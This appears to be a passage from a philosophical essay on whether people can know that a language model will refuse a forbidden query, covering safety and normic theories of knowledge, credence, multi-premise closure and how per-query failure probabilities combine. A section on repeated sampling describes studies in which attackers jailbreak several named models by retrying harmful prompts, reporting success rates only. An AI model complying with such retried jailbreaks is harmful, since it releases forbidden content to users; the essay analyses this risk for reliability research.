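The safety requirement correctly implies that the pyromaniac didn't know her match would light. Friction didn't light the match, and her belief was true only because of a rare burst of radiation. In a very close world, the same match is struck without the burst, and her belief is false there. Her belief was therefore unsafe, even though it had a high chance of being true.

Safety can also explain why we don't know that a lottery ticket will lose, if a world in which it wins is close. Such a world plausibly is close, since only a few numbered balls would have to fall differently. A world in which a marble tunnels through a house seems far more remote. But both events would result from chance, so we need an argument for why one is close and the other isn't. If we describe the marble's fall as a lottery with an enormous number of tickets, tunnelling looks like just another possible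 result of the draw.

Ruth's case depends on the same judgment. For the model to fail, only the random number would have to change, with the model, the query and the settings staying the same. The actual number was far from those that lead to failure, but a pseudo-random generator can produce a completely different number from a slightly different starting state. This makes failure look like a close possibility, and Ruth's belief look unsafe. But if an outcome with a chance of one in a thousand counts as remote because of its low chance, her belief is safe. The plausible assumption that high-chance events could easily happen doesn't settle whether her belief is safe, because failure doesn't have a high chance.

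Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider relaxing the requirement, so that knowledge only requires avoiding false belief in *most* close worlds. Ruth's belief then passes easily. The belief about the ticket passes too. They think this might be welcome, because it is hard to explain why nobody can know that a ticket will lose when so much ordinary knowledge carries similar risks. But the belief about the match also passes, since the match lights by friction in most close worlds. The relaxed requirement therefore no longer excludes the sort of luck that safety was supposed to exclude.

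A defender of safety could also give up any systematic link between chance and closeness. They could then count a winning ticket as close and a failed query as remote, or the other way round. But safety would have little to do with danger in the ordinary sense, and its connection with danger was what made it an attractive condition on knowledge.

### Normic support

Martin Smith's *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* defends a different account of what the ticket's owner lacks. On his *normic* theory, evidence justifies a belief only if, given that evidence, more explanation would be needed if the belief were false than if it were true. Possible situations that require less explanation are more "normal", and a justified belief is one that is true in all the most normal situations compatible with the evidence.

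Normality in this sense differs from frequency. Littlejohn (2020), in *Justification knowledge and normality*, quotes Smith's example of Tim, who may normally be home by six even if he isn't home by then particularly often, as long as there is something to explain when he is late. Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* compares the difference between justification and likelihood to that between a law that holds other things being equal and a bare statistical generalisation.

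Some ticket in the lottery has to win. If the owner's ticket wins, she may be astonished, but no special explanation is needed of why hers won and another didn't. On Smith's theory, she therefore isn't justified in believing that her ticket will lose, however large the lottery. If knowledge requires justification, she doesn't know that it will lose either. Smith argues in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified* that several independent reasons support this result.

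By contrast, if a dry match of a reliable brand fails to light, there is normally a reason, such as a flaw in its head. The pyromaniac's belief is therefore justified, and Smith's theory doesn't explain why she lacks knowledge. The theory could still be right about justification, since a justified belief can be true by luck, but a full account of knowledge would have to add something like safety.

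It is harder to say whether a one-in-a-thousand failure of the model calls for an explanation. Smith contrasts a set of coins with a digital scale. A hundred coins don't have the function of landing about half heads, so it isn't a malfunction if they all land heads. A scale has the function of measuring weight, so a reading far from the true weight shows that something interfered with it, and this explains the error even if the interference was random. Since developers train the model to refuse, a forbidden answer looks more like a wrong reading than like a hundred heads. Someone who knows only that the model was built to refuse and has always refused before might be justified in believing that it will refuse again.

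Ruth knows more than that. She knows that each answer depends on a random draw, and that one draw in a thousand leads to failure. Smith thinks that this sort of detailed information can remove the justification for trusting a scale. Knowing that scales are sometimes randomly disturbed isn't enough to remove it. But if someone knows that a particular random process has taken place, and that one of its outcomes would have badly disturbed the reading, she may be justified only in believing that the reading is *very likely* to be close, even if she doesn't know which outcome that is.

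On this account, Ruth is justified in saying that the model will almost certainly refuse, but not that it will refuse. Engineers could explain why the model has a failure chance of 0.001 instead of zero, perhaps by a gap in the training data. But the model has the same chance of failure when it refuses, so this wouldn't explain why a particular draw led to a failure. Sampling is also how the model normally produces its answers, so the random draw doesn't interfere with the model in the way that a gust of air interferes with a scale.

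This has uncomfortable consequences. A user who has never heard of sampling could be justified in believing that the model will refuse, and lose that justification by learning exactly how reliable it is. In another of Smith's cases, a mechanism will kill a cat only if a hundred fair coins land in one specified sequence, which has a chance of less than one in 10³⁰. On Smith's view, someone who knows about the mechanism still isn't justified in believing that the cat survived. The same reasoning seems to undermine a physicist's belief about a falling marble, since she knows that a random quantum process could make it tunnel.

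Another, more general objection is that someone who wants true beliefs would seem to do better with a belief that is almost certain to be true than with one that is merely true in normal circumstances. McGlynn, in *Justification as 'Would-Be' Knowledge*, defends the more traditional view that justification is a matter of sufficiently high likelihood, and argues that this view can plausibly account for lottery cases. Smith doesn't claim that his arguments settle the matter.

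The normic theory most clearly implies that Ruth doesn't know the model will refuse, but its requirement is hard to meet for anyone who knows the chances in detail. If that requirement is too strict, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure is small enough to ignore, then she can know that the model will refuse, which raises a problem about her credence.

### When knowledge counts as evidence

Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows. The *evidential probability* of a proposition is its probability given all that evidence, starting from a reasonable initial credence function like the one in Lewis's principle. If Ruth knows that the model will refuse, then the refusal is part of her evidence, and its evidential probability is 1:

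Pr(refusal | everything Ruth knows) = 1

But Ruth also knows that the chance of a refusal is 0.999. If everything she knows is admissible, the Principal Principle gives a different value for the same conditional probability:

Pr(refusal | everything Ruth knows) = 0.999

The two equations can't both be true. The conflict isn't specific to language models. For example, Bacon knows that he is having pasta for dinner and that the chance of this is less than 1.

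One way out is to call such knowledge inadmissible. This fits Lewis's rough definition, because the knowledge that the model will refuse bears on the outcome directly, not through its chance. The Principal Principle then doesn't apply to Ruth, and the second equation no longer follows. But if evidential probability also fixes rational credence, she should be certain that the model will refuse. In the earlier example, insurance against a £10,000 loss from failure was worth £10 to her. If her credence in failure is zero, the insurance is worth nothing, and she should accept a bet that pays her a penny if the model refuses and costs her everything she owns if it fails.

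Her credence would also depend on whether the model will in fact refuse, even though the two cases can look exactly the same to her before it answers. If the model is going to refuse, and the other conditions for knowledge hold, her credence should be 1. If it isn't going to refuse, her belief is false, so she doesn't know that it will refuse and her credence should stay at 0.999.

### Bacon's thousand coins

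Bacon shows how far this dependence can go with an example in which a thousand fair coins on different planets are about to be flipped. Someone knows that the coins are fair and that none of them affects any other. The Principal Principle would give each coin a probability of one half of landing tails. Bacon asks what the probability is given everything this person knows.

He assumes that she can rule out at least one sequence of results, such as a thousand heads, or at least that other things she knows rule it out. That sequence then has an evidential probability of zero. But if the coins were independent given her knowledge, the probability of a thousand heads would be the product of each coin's probability of heads. For that product to be zero, some particular coin would need a zero probability of heads, so the probability that it will land tails would already be 1. That is absurd, so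 the coins are not independent given what she knows, even though she knows that none of them affects the others.

Bacon then makes three assumptions about what she would learn by looking at the coins:

- When she sees how one coin landed, she adds that result to her knowledge and loses nothing that she knew before.
- Seeing one coin can't rule out a combination of results for other coins that was previously open.
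- No coin is more informative than any other, in the sense that seeing it would leave fewer sequences open.

Together these imply that the sequences left open by her knowledge are exactly those that differ from the *actual* results in at most some fixed number of places, *k*. (This *k* is a margin for error and has nothing to do with the threshold above.)

Suppose instead that there are only three coins, all of which will land tails, and that *k* is 1. The open sequences are TTT, HTT, THT and TTH. The first coin lands tails in three of the four, so its evidential probability of landing tails is 75%. If it had been going to land heads, its evidential probability of landing heads would have been 75% by the same calculation.

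With a thousand coins the effect is much larger. Bacon suggests a margin of ten, partly because it seems possible to know that ten fair coins won't all land heads, an outcome as unlikely as winning a lottery with 1,024 tickets. Most of the open sequences then differ from the actual one in about ten places out of a thousand, so each coin has a probability of about 0.99 of landing the way it actually will. Even with a margin of sixty, the probability is about 0.94.

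Someone who knows that a coin is fair shouldn't bet on tails at odds of 99 to 1, even if the coin will land tails. Bacon concludes that if all knowledge is evidence, evidential probabilities can't be rational betting odds. They don't seem to measure justification either, since she has no better reason to expect tails from a coin that will land tails than from one that won't. Calling her knowledge inadmissible removes the formal contradiction with the Principal Principle, but leaves a probability that she shouldn't act on.

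A defender of Williamson could reject one of the three assumptions, though each is plausible. For example, if the coins are independent and she already knows they are fair, it is hard to see how looking at one could tell her anything about the rest.

### Knowing without being certain

Another way to resolve the conflict is to deny that knowledge sets credence. Bacon suggests that a proposition is part of someone's evidence at a time only if its chance at that time is 1. Ruth's evidence would include what she has seen, heard, felt or remembered, but not everything she knows. It wouldn't include her knowledge that the model will refuse, so by the Principal Principle her credence should still be 0.999. Alternatively, one could keep Williamson's definition of evidence and say that evidential probability doesn't guide betting or confidence, although its purpose would then be less clear.

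Either version lets Ruth know that the model will refuse while being slightly less than certain of it. But then knowing something would not always entitle a person to rely on it. Hawthorne finds it plausible that someone who knows a proposition may use it as a premise in deciding what to do. By that rule, Ruth could reason that the model will refuse, that insurance against failure will therefore pay nothing, and that she shouldn't buy it at any price. If her credence is 0.999, however, she would be wrong to turn down the insurance at £5. Hill and Schechter's view that practical reasoning depends mainly on degrees of belief fits better here.

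The remaining option is to deny that Ruth knows that the model will refuse, as a follower of Smith would do anyway. But denying knowledge only in cases that resemble lotteries doesn't remove the general conflict, which arises whenever someone knows that an event will happen and also knows that its chance is less than 1, as with Bacon's dinner. Denying knowledge in all of these cases would mean accepting the sceptic's rule. Bacon also points out that it isn't enough to deny knowledge of the lottery result. If he knows that he won't own a mansion and that he would own one if he won, then the evidential probability that he will win is zero, even if we deny that he knows he won't.

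Separating knowledge from credence seems the least problematic of these options. It allows for ordinary knowledge of the future and gives sensible odds for both Ruth and the coins. On this view, Ruth should pay up to £10 for the insurance even if she knows that the model will refuse.

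## How per-query probabilities combine over many queries

How much less confident Felix should be than Ruth depends on whether the queries all carry the same risk, whether he knows what that risk is, and whether one cause could make many of them fail together.

### Equal, independent risks

In the running example, the queries are independent and share the same failure probability *p*. The probability that two queries both avoid failure is therefore (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for *n* queries it is:

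P(no failure in n queries) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, this probability is 99.9% for one query, 99% for ten, 90.5% for a hundred and 36.8% for a thousand. For a million queries it is less than one in 10⁴³⁴. Felix knows these chances, so by the Principal Principle they should also be his credences.

He might also ask how long a run he can predict with a credence of at least *t*. He needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ t. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≥ ln t. Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

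n ≤ ln t / ln(1 − p)

For t = 0.99 and p = 0.001, the right-hand side is 10.04, so Felix can be 99% confident of no failures for only ten queries. His credence in no failures stays above one half for up to 692 queries.

Solving for p instead gives p ≤ 1 − t^(1/n). To be 99% confident of a million queries without a failure, Felix would need a model that fails about once in 100 million queries, which is 100,000 times less often than his current one.

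Multiplying the number of queries, n, by the probability of failure on each, p, is accurate enough when the result is small. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) bounds the probability of at least one failure in independent trials between 1 − e^(−np) and np. If np is 0.01, the bounds are 0.995% and 1%. If np is 1, as in Felix's case, they are 63% and 100%, and multiplication is no longer accurate because it treats a likely failure as certain.

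### Queries with different risks

Real queries differ in how likely they are to produce a failure. Jones and colleagues define the *aggregate risk* of a batch as the probability of at least one failure when the model gives one output for each query. If the first query fails with probability p₁, the second with p₂ and so on, then:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The *worst-query risk* is the largest single probability in the batch. The aggregate risk is never smaller than the worst-query risk and can be far larger. In Felix's queue, the worst-query risk is 0.1% and the aggregate risk is 63%.

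The average failure probability isn't enough to work out the aggregate risk. In each row of this table, a batch of a thousand queries has an average failure probability of 0.001:

| Queries that carry all the risk | Failure probability of each | Chance of no failure in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 36.8% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 36.6% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 34.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |

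The chance of a clean record falls as the risk becomes more concentrated. To see why, take two queries whose failure probabilities are p + d and p − d, so that their average is p. The chance that neither fails is:

(1 − p − d)(1 − p + d) = (1 − p)² − d²

This is highest when d is zero. In a larger batch, the chance of a clean record therefore rises when any two unequal probabilities move closer together and their average stays the same, unless another query is certain to fail. For a given average, the chance is highest when all the risks are equal. The table also shows that concentrating the risk in fewer queries makes little difference until some individual risks are large. Someone who knows only that the average is 0.001 and that no query has more than a 1% chance of failing can still put the chance of no failures in a thousand queries at about 37%.

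This effect depends on a fixed batch with a known mix of risks. If someone instead draws each query at random from a very large pool, the draws are independent and each has the pool's average probability of failure. The chance of no failures in n draws is then (1 − average)ⁿ, however unevenly the pool spreads its risk. If Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate of 0.22% is exactly right for some pool of requests, a thousand random draws from that pool have about an 11% chance of containing no failure.

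### When the failure probability is unknown

So far Felix has known the probabilities. Suppose now that every query has the same failure probability, but he doesn't know what it is. He has a credence of one half that it is zero and one half that it is 0.002. His credence that the next query will fail is the average, 0.001, exactly as before. But his credence in a clean thousand is higher:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) = 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.135) = 0.57

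If he put the average into the formula for equal risks, he would get 37%. But that formula assumes that the queries are independent. They are independent *given* either value of p, but no longer in his credence. After one failure, he would know that p is 0.002, and his credence that the next query will fail would double. One refusal would slightly raise his confidence that p is zero.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) works out how strong this dependence is. When two attempts share the same unknown probability, the covariance of their results equals the variance of that probability. In Felix's case this makes the correlation between any two results only about 0.001, but over a thousand queries that is enough to raise his credence in a clean record from 37% to 57%.

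The error from using the average can be much larger. For the earlier query, Ruth had a 90% credence in a failure chance of 0.001 and a 10% credence in one of 0.05. If she sends it a thousand times, using the average chance of 0.0059 gives a 0.3% chance of no failures. Her credence in no failures should be about 33%, almost all of it from the possibility that the failure chance is 0.001.

Felix's credence in a clean record also never falls below 50%, however long the run, because he gives 50% credence to the model being unable to fail. Engineers reason the same way about conventional software. In the theory of certification that *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes to test, an assessor first estimates the probability that a program has no faults. The probability that it survives *n* independent demands, such as flights, is P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 −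 p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a faulty program fails on each demand. For very long runs, only the first term matters. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reaches the same limit from cautious assumptions, and adds that the guaranteed confidence falls to zero after a single failure.

Such a floor makes sense for a system that might be perfect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system simple enough to be free of faults. The floor is harder to justify for a language model, because the conversion from scores to probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Every forbidden answer therefore has some chance of appearing, unless the decoder discards improbable tokens or a separate filter blocks the answer. But over a limited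 number of queries, a tiny probability has almost the same effect as zero. If Felix replaces zero with one in a billion, his credence in a clean record is still almost 50% for a million queries, and it falls to about 18% for a billion.

### Why the two effects point in opposite directions

Unequal risks lower the chance of a clean record, while uncertainty about a shared risk raises it, even though both cases involve probabilities above and below the average. With unequal queries, the same batch contains both high and low risks, and a safe query can't make up for one that is certain to fail. When Felix is unsure about p, only one of the two possible values is correct, and it applies to every query.

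It helps to look at the expected number of failures, which is the average over many batches of the same kind. For a thousand queries with an average failure probability of 0.001, this number is 1 in every example. It also equals the probability of at least one failure times the average number of failures in those batches that have any. So:

P(at least one failure) = expected number of failures / average number in batches with a failure

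If one query is certain to fail and the rest can't, every batch has exactly one failure, so the probability of at least one failure is 1/1, or 100%. With equal, independent risks, batches with a failure contain 1.58 failures on average, so the probability is 1/1.58, or 63%. With Felix's uncertainty about p, batches with a failure contain about 2.3 on average, because failures occur only if the failure rate is 0.002, and the probability is 43%. The probability falls across these cases because the same average number of failures per batch is concentrated in fewer batches.

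Both effects can occur at once. Suppose Felix thinks there is a 50% chance that each of the thousand queries has a 0.001 chance of failing, and a 50% chance that exactly one of them is certain to fail. He should calculate the chance of no failures under each hypothesis, then average the two: (0.5 × 36.8%) + (0.5 × 0%), or about 18%. If he averaged the probabilities for each query first, he would get 37% again.

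### Shared causes

Failures can also cluster when one event affects many queries. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a faulty software update switches off the model's refusals for a whole day, and that the model otherwise never fails. Each of the day's thousand queries still has a failure chance of 0.001, but the chance of a day without failures is 99.9%. The expected number of failures is still 1, because all thousand queries fail on the rare bad day.

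Less extreme cases lie in between. If the thousand queries come in a hundred groups of ten near-copies, and the queries in each group either all fail or all succeed, there are only a hundred independent chances to fail. The probability of no failures is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

Dependence can also make a clean record less likely. If a fault affects exactly one query in every block of a thousand, at a random position, each query has a failure chance of 0.001, but a block with no failures is impossible.

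If each query has a 0.001 probability of failure, the chance of a thousand queries without a failure can be anywhere from 0% to 99.9%, depending on how failures on different queries are related. However they are related, the probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the per-query probabilities. For ten queries at 0.001 each, it is at most 1%. A failure probability of one in 100 million per query also guarantees at least a 99% chance of a million queries without a failure.

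If a language model makes fresh random draws for each answer, the results are independent given the queries, the weights and the settings. Dependence usually comes from something the queries share, such as a change to the settings or a wording that gets past the model's refusals and that many users copy.

The same flaw can affect several models. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, gave four models banking tasks in a simulated office, with eight attempts per model at each task. On one task, all 32 attempts failed the same check on how much money was available for payments to suppliers. In a failure that Rupawalla traced, the model read how much of the loan the customer had already drawn but left that amount out of the calculation. On average, the models completed between 34% and 55% of such single-turn attempts. If each attempt had independently had its model's average chance of success, the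 chance of all 32 failing on a given task would be about one in 60 million, so the task's difficulty for all four models is a much better explanation.

### Power laws in repeated sampling

Large experiments on repeated sampling show what happens when the probabilities vary from query to query. A model makes many attempts at each problem, and the experimenters count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. When the problem is to jailbreak a model (get it to break its own rules), the attacker's success is a failure in the sense used for Ruth and Felix.

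If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all miss is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This falls exponentially, since every further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. Across many problems, however, the average share still unsolved after *k* attempts often follows a power law, falling roughly in proportion to *k*^(−*b*) for some constant *b*. Progress is then far slower, because the number of attempts must double each time to cut the unsolved share by the same factor.

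Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They used data from two earlier experiments, one with small Pythia models on 128 maths problems and one with attempts to jailbreak Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 on 159 harmful prompts. They found the expected exponential fall for each problem or prompt. The power law appeared only in the average, and they traced it to a small share of problems with extremely low success probabilities.

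If the success probabilities of a large set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that a problem remains unsolved after k attempts, (1 − p)ᵏ, is 1/(k + 1). So 10% of the problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. By contrast, a single problem with p = 0.5 has a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after 9 attempts and less than one chance in 10²⁹ after 99. After many attempts, most of the unsolved problems in the set have p below about 1/k, and the share of problems with p that low shrinks only in proportion to 1/k.

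More generally, suppose the density of success probabilities near zero is close to c × p^(b−1), with c constant. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) substitutes z = pk to show that the average of (1 − p)ᵏ then becomes a constant times k^(−b) for large k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, that if the average follows a power law, the density must have this form near zero.

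In the jailbreaking data, Llama 3 8B is an exception that supports this account. Its unsolved share fell faster than any power law. The attackers had succeeded on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of very resistant prompts to slow the average decline.

For Ruth, a tail of this kind affects how quickly she should lose confidence in a clean record if she picks a query at random and sends it over and over. Her credence that the first answer will be a refusal is 99.9% in every column below:

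| Answers to the same query | p known to be 0.001 | p spread evenly from 0 to 0.002 | p equally likely to be 0 or 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 43% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 5% | 50% |
| 100,000 | less than 10⁻⁴³ | 0.5% | 50% |

With the even spread, her credence in a clean record has no floor, but it falls only roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers. This slow decline occurs when she resends one query. If she instead draws a new query at random each time and knows how the probabilities are spread over the pool, her credence follows the first column in all three cases.

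### Success on every attempt

Tests of agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools to carry out tasks, now often report the answer to a version of Felix's question. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged across tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that *at least one* of *k* attempts succeeds. For a task with success probability ρ, pass^k is ρᵏ, which is the product formula with ρ in place of 1 − p.

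Testers can estimate pass^2, the probability that a model succeeds on both of two attempts at a task, by counting pairs of attempts. If a model succeeds on 6 of 8 attempts, the 8 attempts form 28 pairs, and both attempts succeeded in 15 of those pairs. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 15/28, or about 54%.

The average pass^k over tasks is usually higher than the average success rate would suggest. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which 75% of tasks have a success probability of 0.2 and the other 25% have one of 0.8. The average success rate is 0.35, and its square is about 0.12, but the average pass^2 is (0.75 × 0.04) + (0.25 × 0.64) = 0.19. As with Felix's uncertainty about p, this happens because all the attempts at a task share one probability.

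Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. Results for five of the models show how much the average can hide:

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
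| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 89.3% |

The third column comes from Li and colleagues' task counts. They publish pass^20 figures that are mostly a little higher, such as 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes then contributes 0.36 instead of 0. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this method overestimates pass^k on average.

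GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeed about equally often per attempt, but Astra is more than three times as likely to pass all 20 attempts at a task. Astra passed every attempt on 231 tasks, failed every attempt on 147, and had mixed results on the other 129, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408. If either model had the same success probability on every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on at most about one task in 50,000. Some of the variation between attempts came from the simulated customer, whose wording changed each time.

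*Bank-World* reports similar results for newer models. In its multi-turn tasks, where a simulated employee can change the instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 44% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol 42.5%. But Opus's pass^2, pass^4 and pass^8 were 30%, 16% and 8%, while Sol's were 36%, 29% and 20%. Sol failed every attempt at 11 of the 25 tasks and passed every attempt at five. With only 25 tasks, each counts for four percentage points of pass^8, so the exact gap between the models means little. Rupawalla also cautions that pass^k predicts fresh attempts only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays the same.

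If Claude Opus 5 is given 20 different tasks drawn at random from the same population, the chance that it succeeds at all of them is its average success rate to the 20th power, 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. A manager might mistake its pass^20 of 47.5% for this chance, but pass^20 applies to repeated attempts at the same task.

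## Many small risks: whether separate pieces of knowledge add up

Felix's defence was that he had only combined Ruth's statements. If Ruth can know that the model will refuse the next query, then presumably Felix can know the same about each query in his queue, and it seems that he could combine this knowledge to know that the model will refuse them all. But the chance that the model refuses all thousand is only 37%, and for longer queues it soon becomes negligible.

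### Multi-premise closure

The defence relies on a principle called *multi-premise closure*. In *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2008) says roughly that if someone knows each of several premises, and comes to believe a conclusion solely by competently deducing it from them while still knowing them all, then she knows the conclusion.

Multi-premise closure is hard to give up, because people constantly learn things by combining what they know. A detective may know that the thief had a key, that only three people had keys, and that two of them were abroad. If the principle fails, she could know all three facts, correctly deduce who the thief is, and still not know who did it.

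Felix can apply the principle one query at a time. He knows that the model will refuse the first query and that it will refuse the second, so he deduces that it will refuse both. He then adds the third query, and after 999 deductions he believes that the model will refuse all thousand. If he knew each premise and the principle is true, he also knows this conclusion.

With a queue of ten thousand queries, the same reasoning implies that Felix can know the model will refuse them all, though the chance of that is about one in 22,000. This conflicts with Low Chance, the principle that a belief with a low chance of being true isn't knowledge. So for a long enough queue, at least one of three claims must be false: that Felix can know of each query that the model will refuse it, multi-premise closure, or Low Chance.

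Lasonen-Aarnio defends the idea behind Low Chance by appealing to luck. A belief that had a high chance of being false but turns out true is true by luck, and luck of this kind rules out knowledge. She considers this the strongest case against multi-premise closure, though she grants that it shows only that we must reject some very plausible assumption.

A defender of closure might reply that nobody rational would believe such an improbable conclusion, so the principle never applies to it. But Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that a person's credence needn't match the chance. If Felix had good but misleading evidence that the model is far more reliable than it is, he could rationally believe that it will refuse all ten thousand.

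Another possible reply is to limit how much one person can know at a time, so that the chance of an error somewhere among the things they know is never high. Felix could then know, for some of the queries but not all of them, that the model will refuse. But he has the same grounds for his belief about each query, so any choice of which beliefs count as knowledge would be arbitrary.

### The preface paradox

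Authors face an everyday version of this problem. Suppose a historian has carefully checked every statement in her new book and believes each one. In the preface she still apologises for the errors that surely remain, because every book of this length has some. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but they are inconsistent, because if every statement is true, the book contains no errors. The philosopher David Makinson published this puzzle, the *paradox of the preface*, in 1965.

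The apology is easy to justify with numbers. If the book contains 3,000 factual statements, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that the book has no errors is about 5%.

Lasonen-Aarnio applies a case of this kind to knowledge. Suppose that the historian's book is one of the rare ones without a mistake. She can surely know each statement in it, such as the date of a battle that she looked up in three archives. Multi-premise closure then implies that she could come to know, by deduction, that the whole book is free of errors. But she has the same strong evidence as any other author that her book contains a mistake. That evidence seems to prevent her from knowing that every statement is true, without preventing her from knowing any particular statement.

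Felix's queue is more like the book than a lottery. In a lottery that must have a winner, nobody can know that every ticket will lose, because one of them will win. But the model could refuse every query in the queue, just as a book could be free of errors, so Felix's claim could be true.

The obvious solution is to give up multi-premise closure, at least for long lists. The historian then knows that each statement is true but not that they all are, and Felix likewise knows something about each member of the queue that he doesn't know about all of them together.

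### The marbles argument

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio have another argument, which doesn't use closure. It relies on the tiny chance that a dropped marble will tunnel through the floor. In their example, an enormous number of people each drop a marble at the same moment. Each person believes that their own marble will land on the floor, and has no beliefs about the other marbles. There are so many people that at least one marble will very probably tunnel, but in fact they all land on the floor.

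The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that each person knows that her own marble will land on the floor.
2. Knowledge requires safe belief, so each person's belief is true in every close world in which she holds it.
3. Anything that has a high chance of happening does happen in some close world, one with the same past as the actual world and a different future.
4. It is highly likely that at least one marble will tunnel, so in some close world at least one does.
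5. The person who dropped that marble had already formed her belief, so she also holds it in that world, where it is false.
6. Her belief is therefore unsafe, and she doesn't know that her marble will land on the floor, which contradicts step 1.

So not everyone knows. Since everyone has the same evidence, it would be arbitrary to say that some know and others don't. But if none of them knows, then whether a person knows where her own marble is going depends on what strangers are doing elsewhere, and she would have known if fewer of them had dropped one.

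Limiting how much each person can know doesn't help here, because each person needs to know only one thing. The marbles don't have to be independent either, as long as it is highly likely that at least one will tunnel. A similar problem arises for knowledge of the past. If everyone's marble fell unseen at noon, the same doubts apply to each person's belief at 12:01 that their marble is on the floor.

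For the language model, the numbers are ordinary. Suppose ten thousand people each send the model one query, and each believes it will refuse hers. The chance that it complies with at least one query is 99.995%. If the argument is sound, they can't all know that the model will refuse, even if it does refuse every query. Whether Ruth knows what it will do with her query would then depend on how many other people are using it.

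### The cost of letting everyone know

Avoiding scepticism requires rejecting step 2, rejecting step 3, or changing what "close" means. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio discuss all three and find a drawback in each.

The relaxed safety requirement, which tolerates false belief in a few close worlds, lets each of the ten thousand people know that the model will refuse her query. But it also counts the pyromaniac's lucky belief about her match as safe, and it makes multi-premise closure fail, even with only two premises. Suppose that a belief must be true in at least 90% of close worlds. Someone believes that it will rain, and that if it rains she should take an umbrella. Each belief is true in 92% of close worlds, but both might be true together in as few as 84%. She could therefore know both premises and conclude from them that she should take an umbrella, yet not know that conclusion.

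Another option is to judge how close a possible world is separately for each person. When people ask whether someone could easily have been wrong, they usually want to know what could easily have happened to that person. A world in which a stranger's marble tunnels might be close for the stranger but remote for Ruth, so the strangers no longer affect what she knows.

But this doesn't help a single person who has many beliefs. If Suzy drops a huge number of marbles herself, one of them will tunnel in some world that is close for her. So she can't know where each of them will land, though she could have if she had dropped only a few. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider giving extra weight to the outcomes that matter most to a person. Someone might then know that her friend will survive the night, but not that an equally healthy acquaintance will, merely because she cares less about him. The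 problem also remains for people with very many friends.

One can avoid these results by judging closeness separately for each *belief*. Felix's belief about the seventeenth query then has its own set of close worlds, and the model refuses that query in all of them, whatever it does with the others. His belief that the model will refuse every query has a different set of close worlds, and in some of these the model fails to refuse a query. He can therefore know of each query that the model will refuse it, without knowing that it will refuse them all. Multi-premise closure fails again, but Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call this "far from devastating" and take the option seriously.

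This view does avoid making knowledge depend on strangers or on how many beliefs someone has. A critic could still object that it has no independent basis for deciding which worlds count as close. The worlds in which the seventeenth query fails are remote when Felix thinks about that query alone, yet at least some such failures must be close when he thinks about the whole queue. The main reason for drawing the boundary this way seems to be that it gives the desired answers.

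The remaining option is to reject step 3 and allow that even a very probable event may happen in no close world. This leaves closure intact, but it weakens the connection between safe belief and ordinary danger, and safety would no longer explain why people don't know things that have a low chance of being true. Someone could rule out such knowledge for another reason, but she would then have to either give up multi-premise closure or accept much more scepticism.

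### Williamson's defence of improbable knowledge

Williamson defends multi-premise closure. In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, he points out that the problem arises for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge, not just his own. Everyday judgments credit people with knowing many independent and equally probable things about the future at the same time. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), he argues that people don't have to choose between scepticism and giving up closure, because in extreme cases they know truths that are objectively improbable.

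His reason is that safety depends on what is true in close worlds, not on probability. If the model refuses the first query in every close world, and refuses the second query in every close world, then it refuses both in every close world. The same holds for a million queries. High probability doesn't work this way, since two claims can each be highly probable when their conjunction is less so. If knowledge has the structure of safety, we should expect multi-premise closure to hold. On this view, separate pieces of knowledge carry no small dangers that could add up, because if the model fails on a query in any close world, Felix never knew that it would refuse that query.

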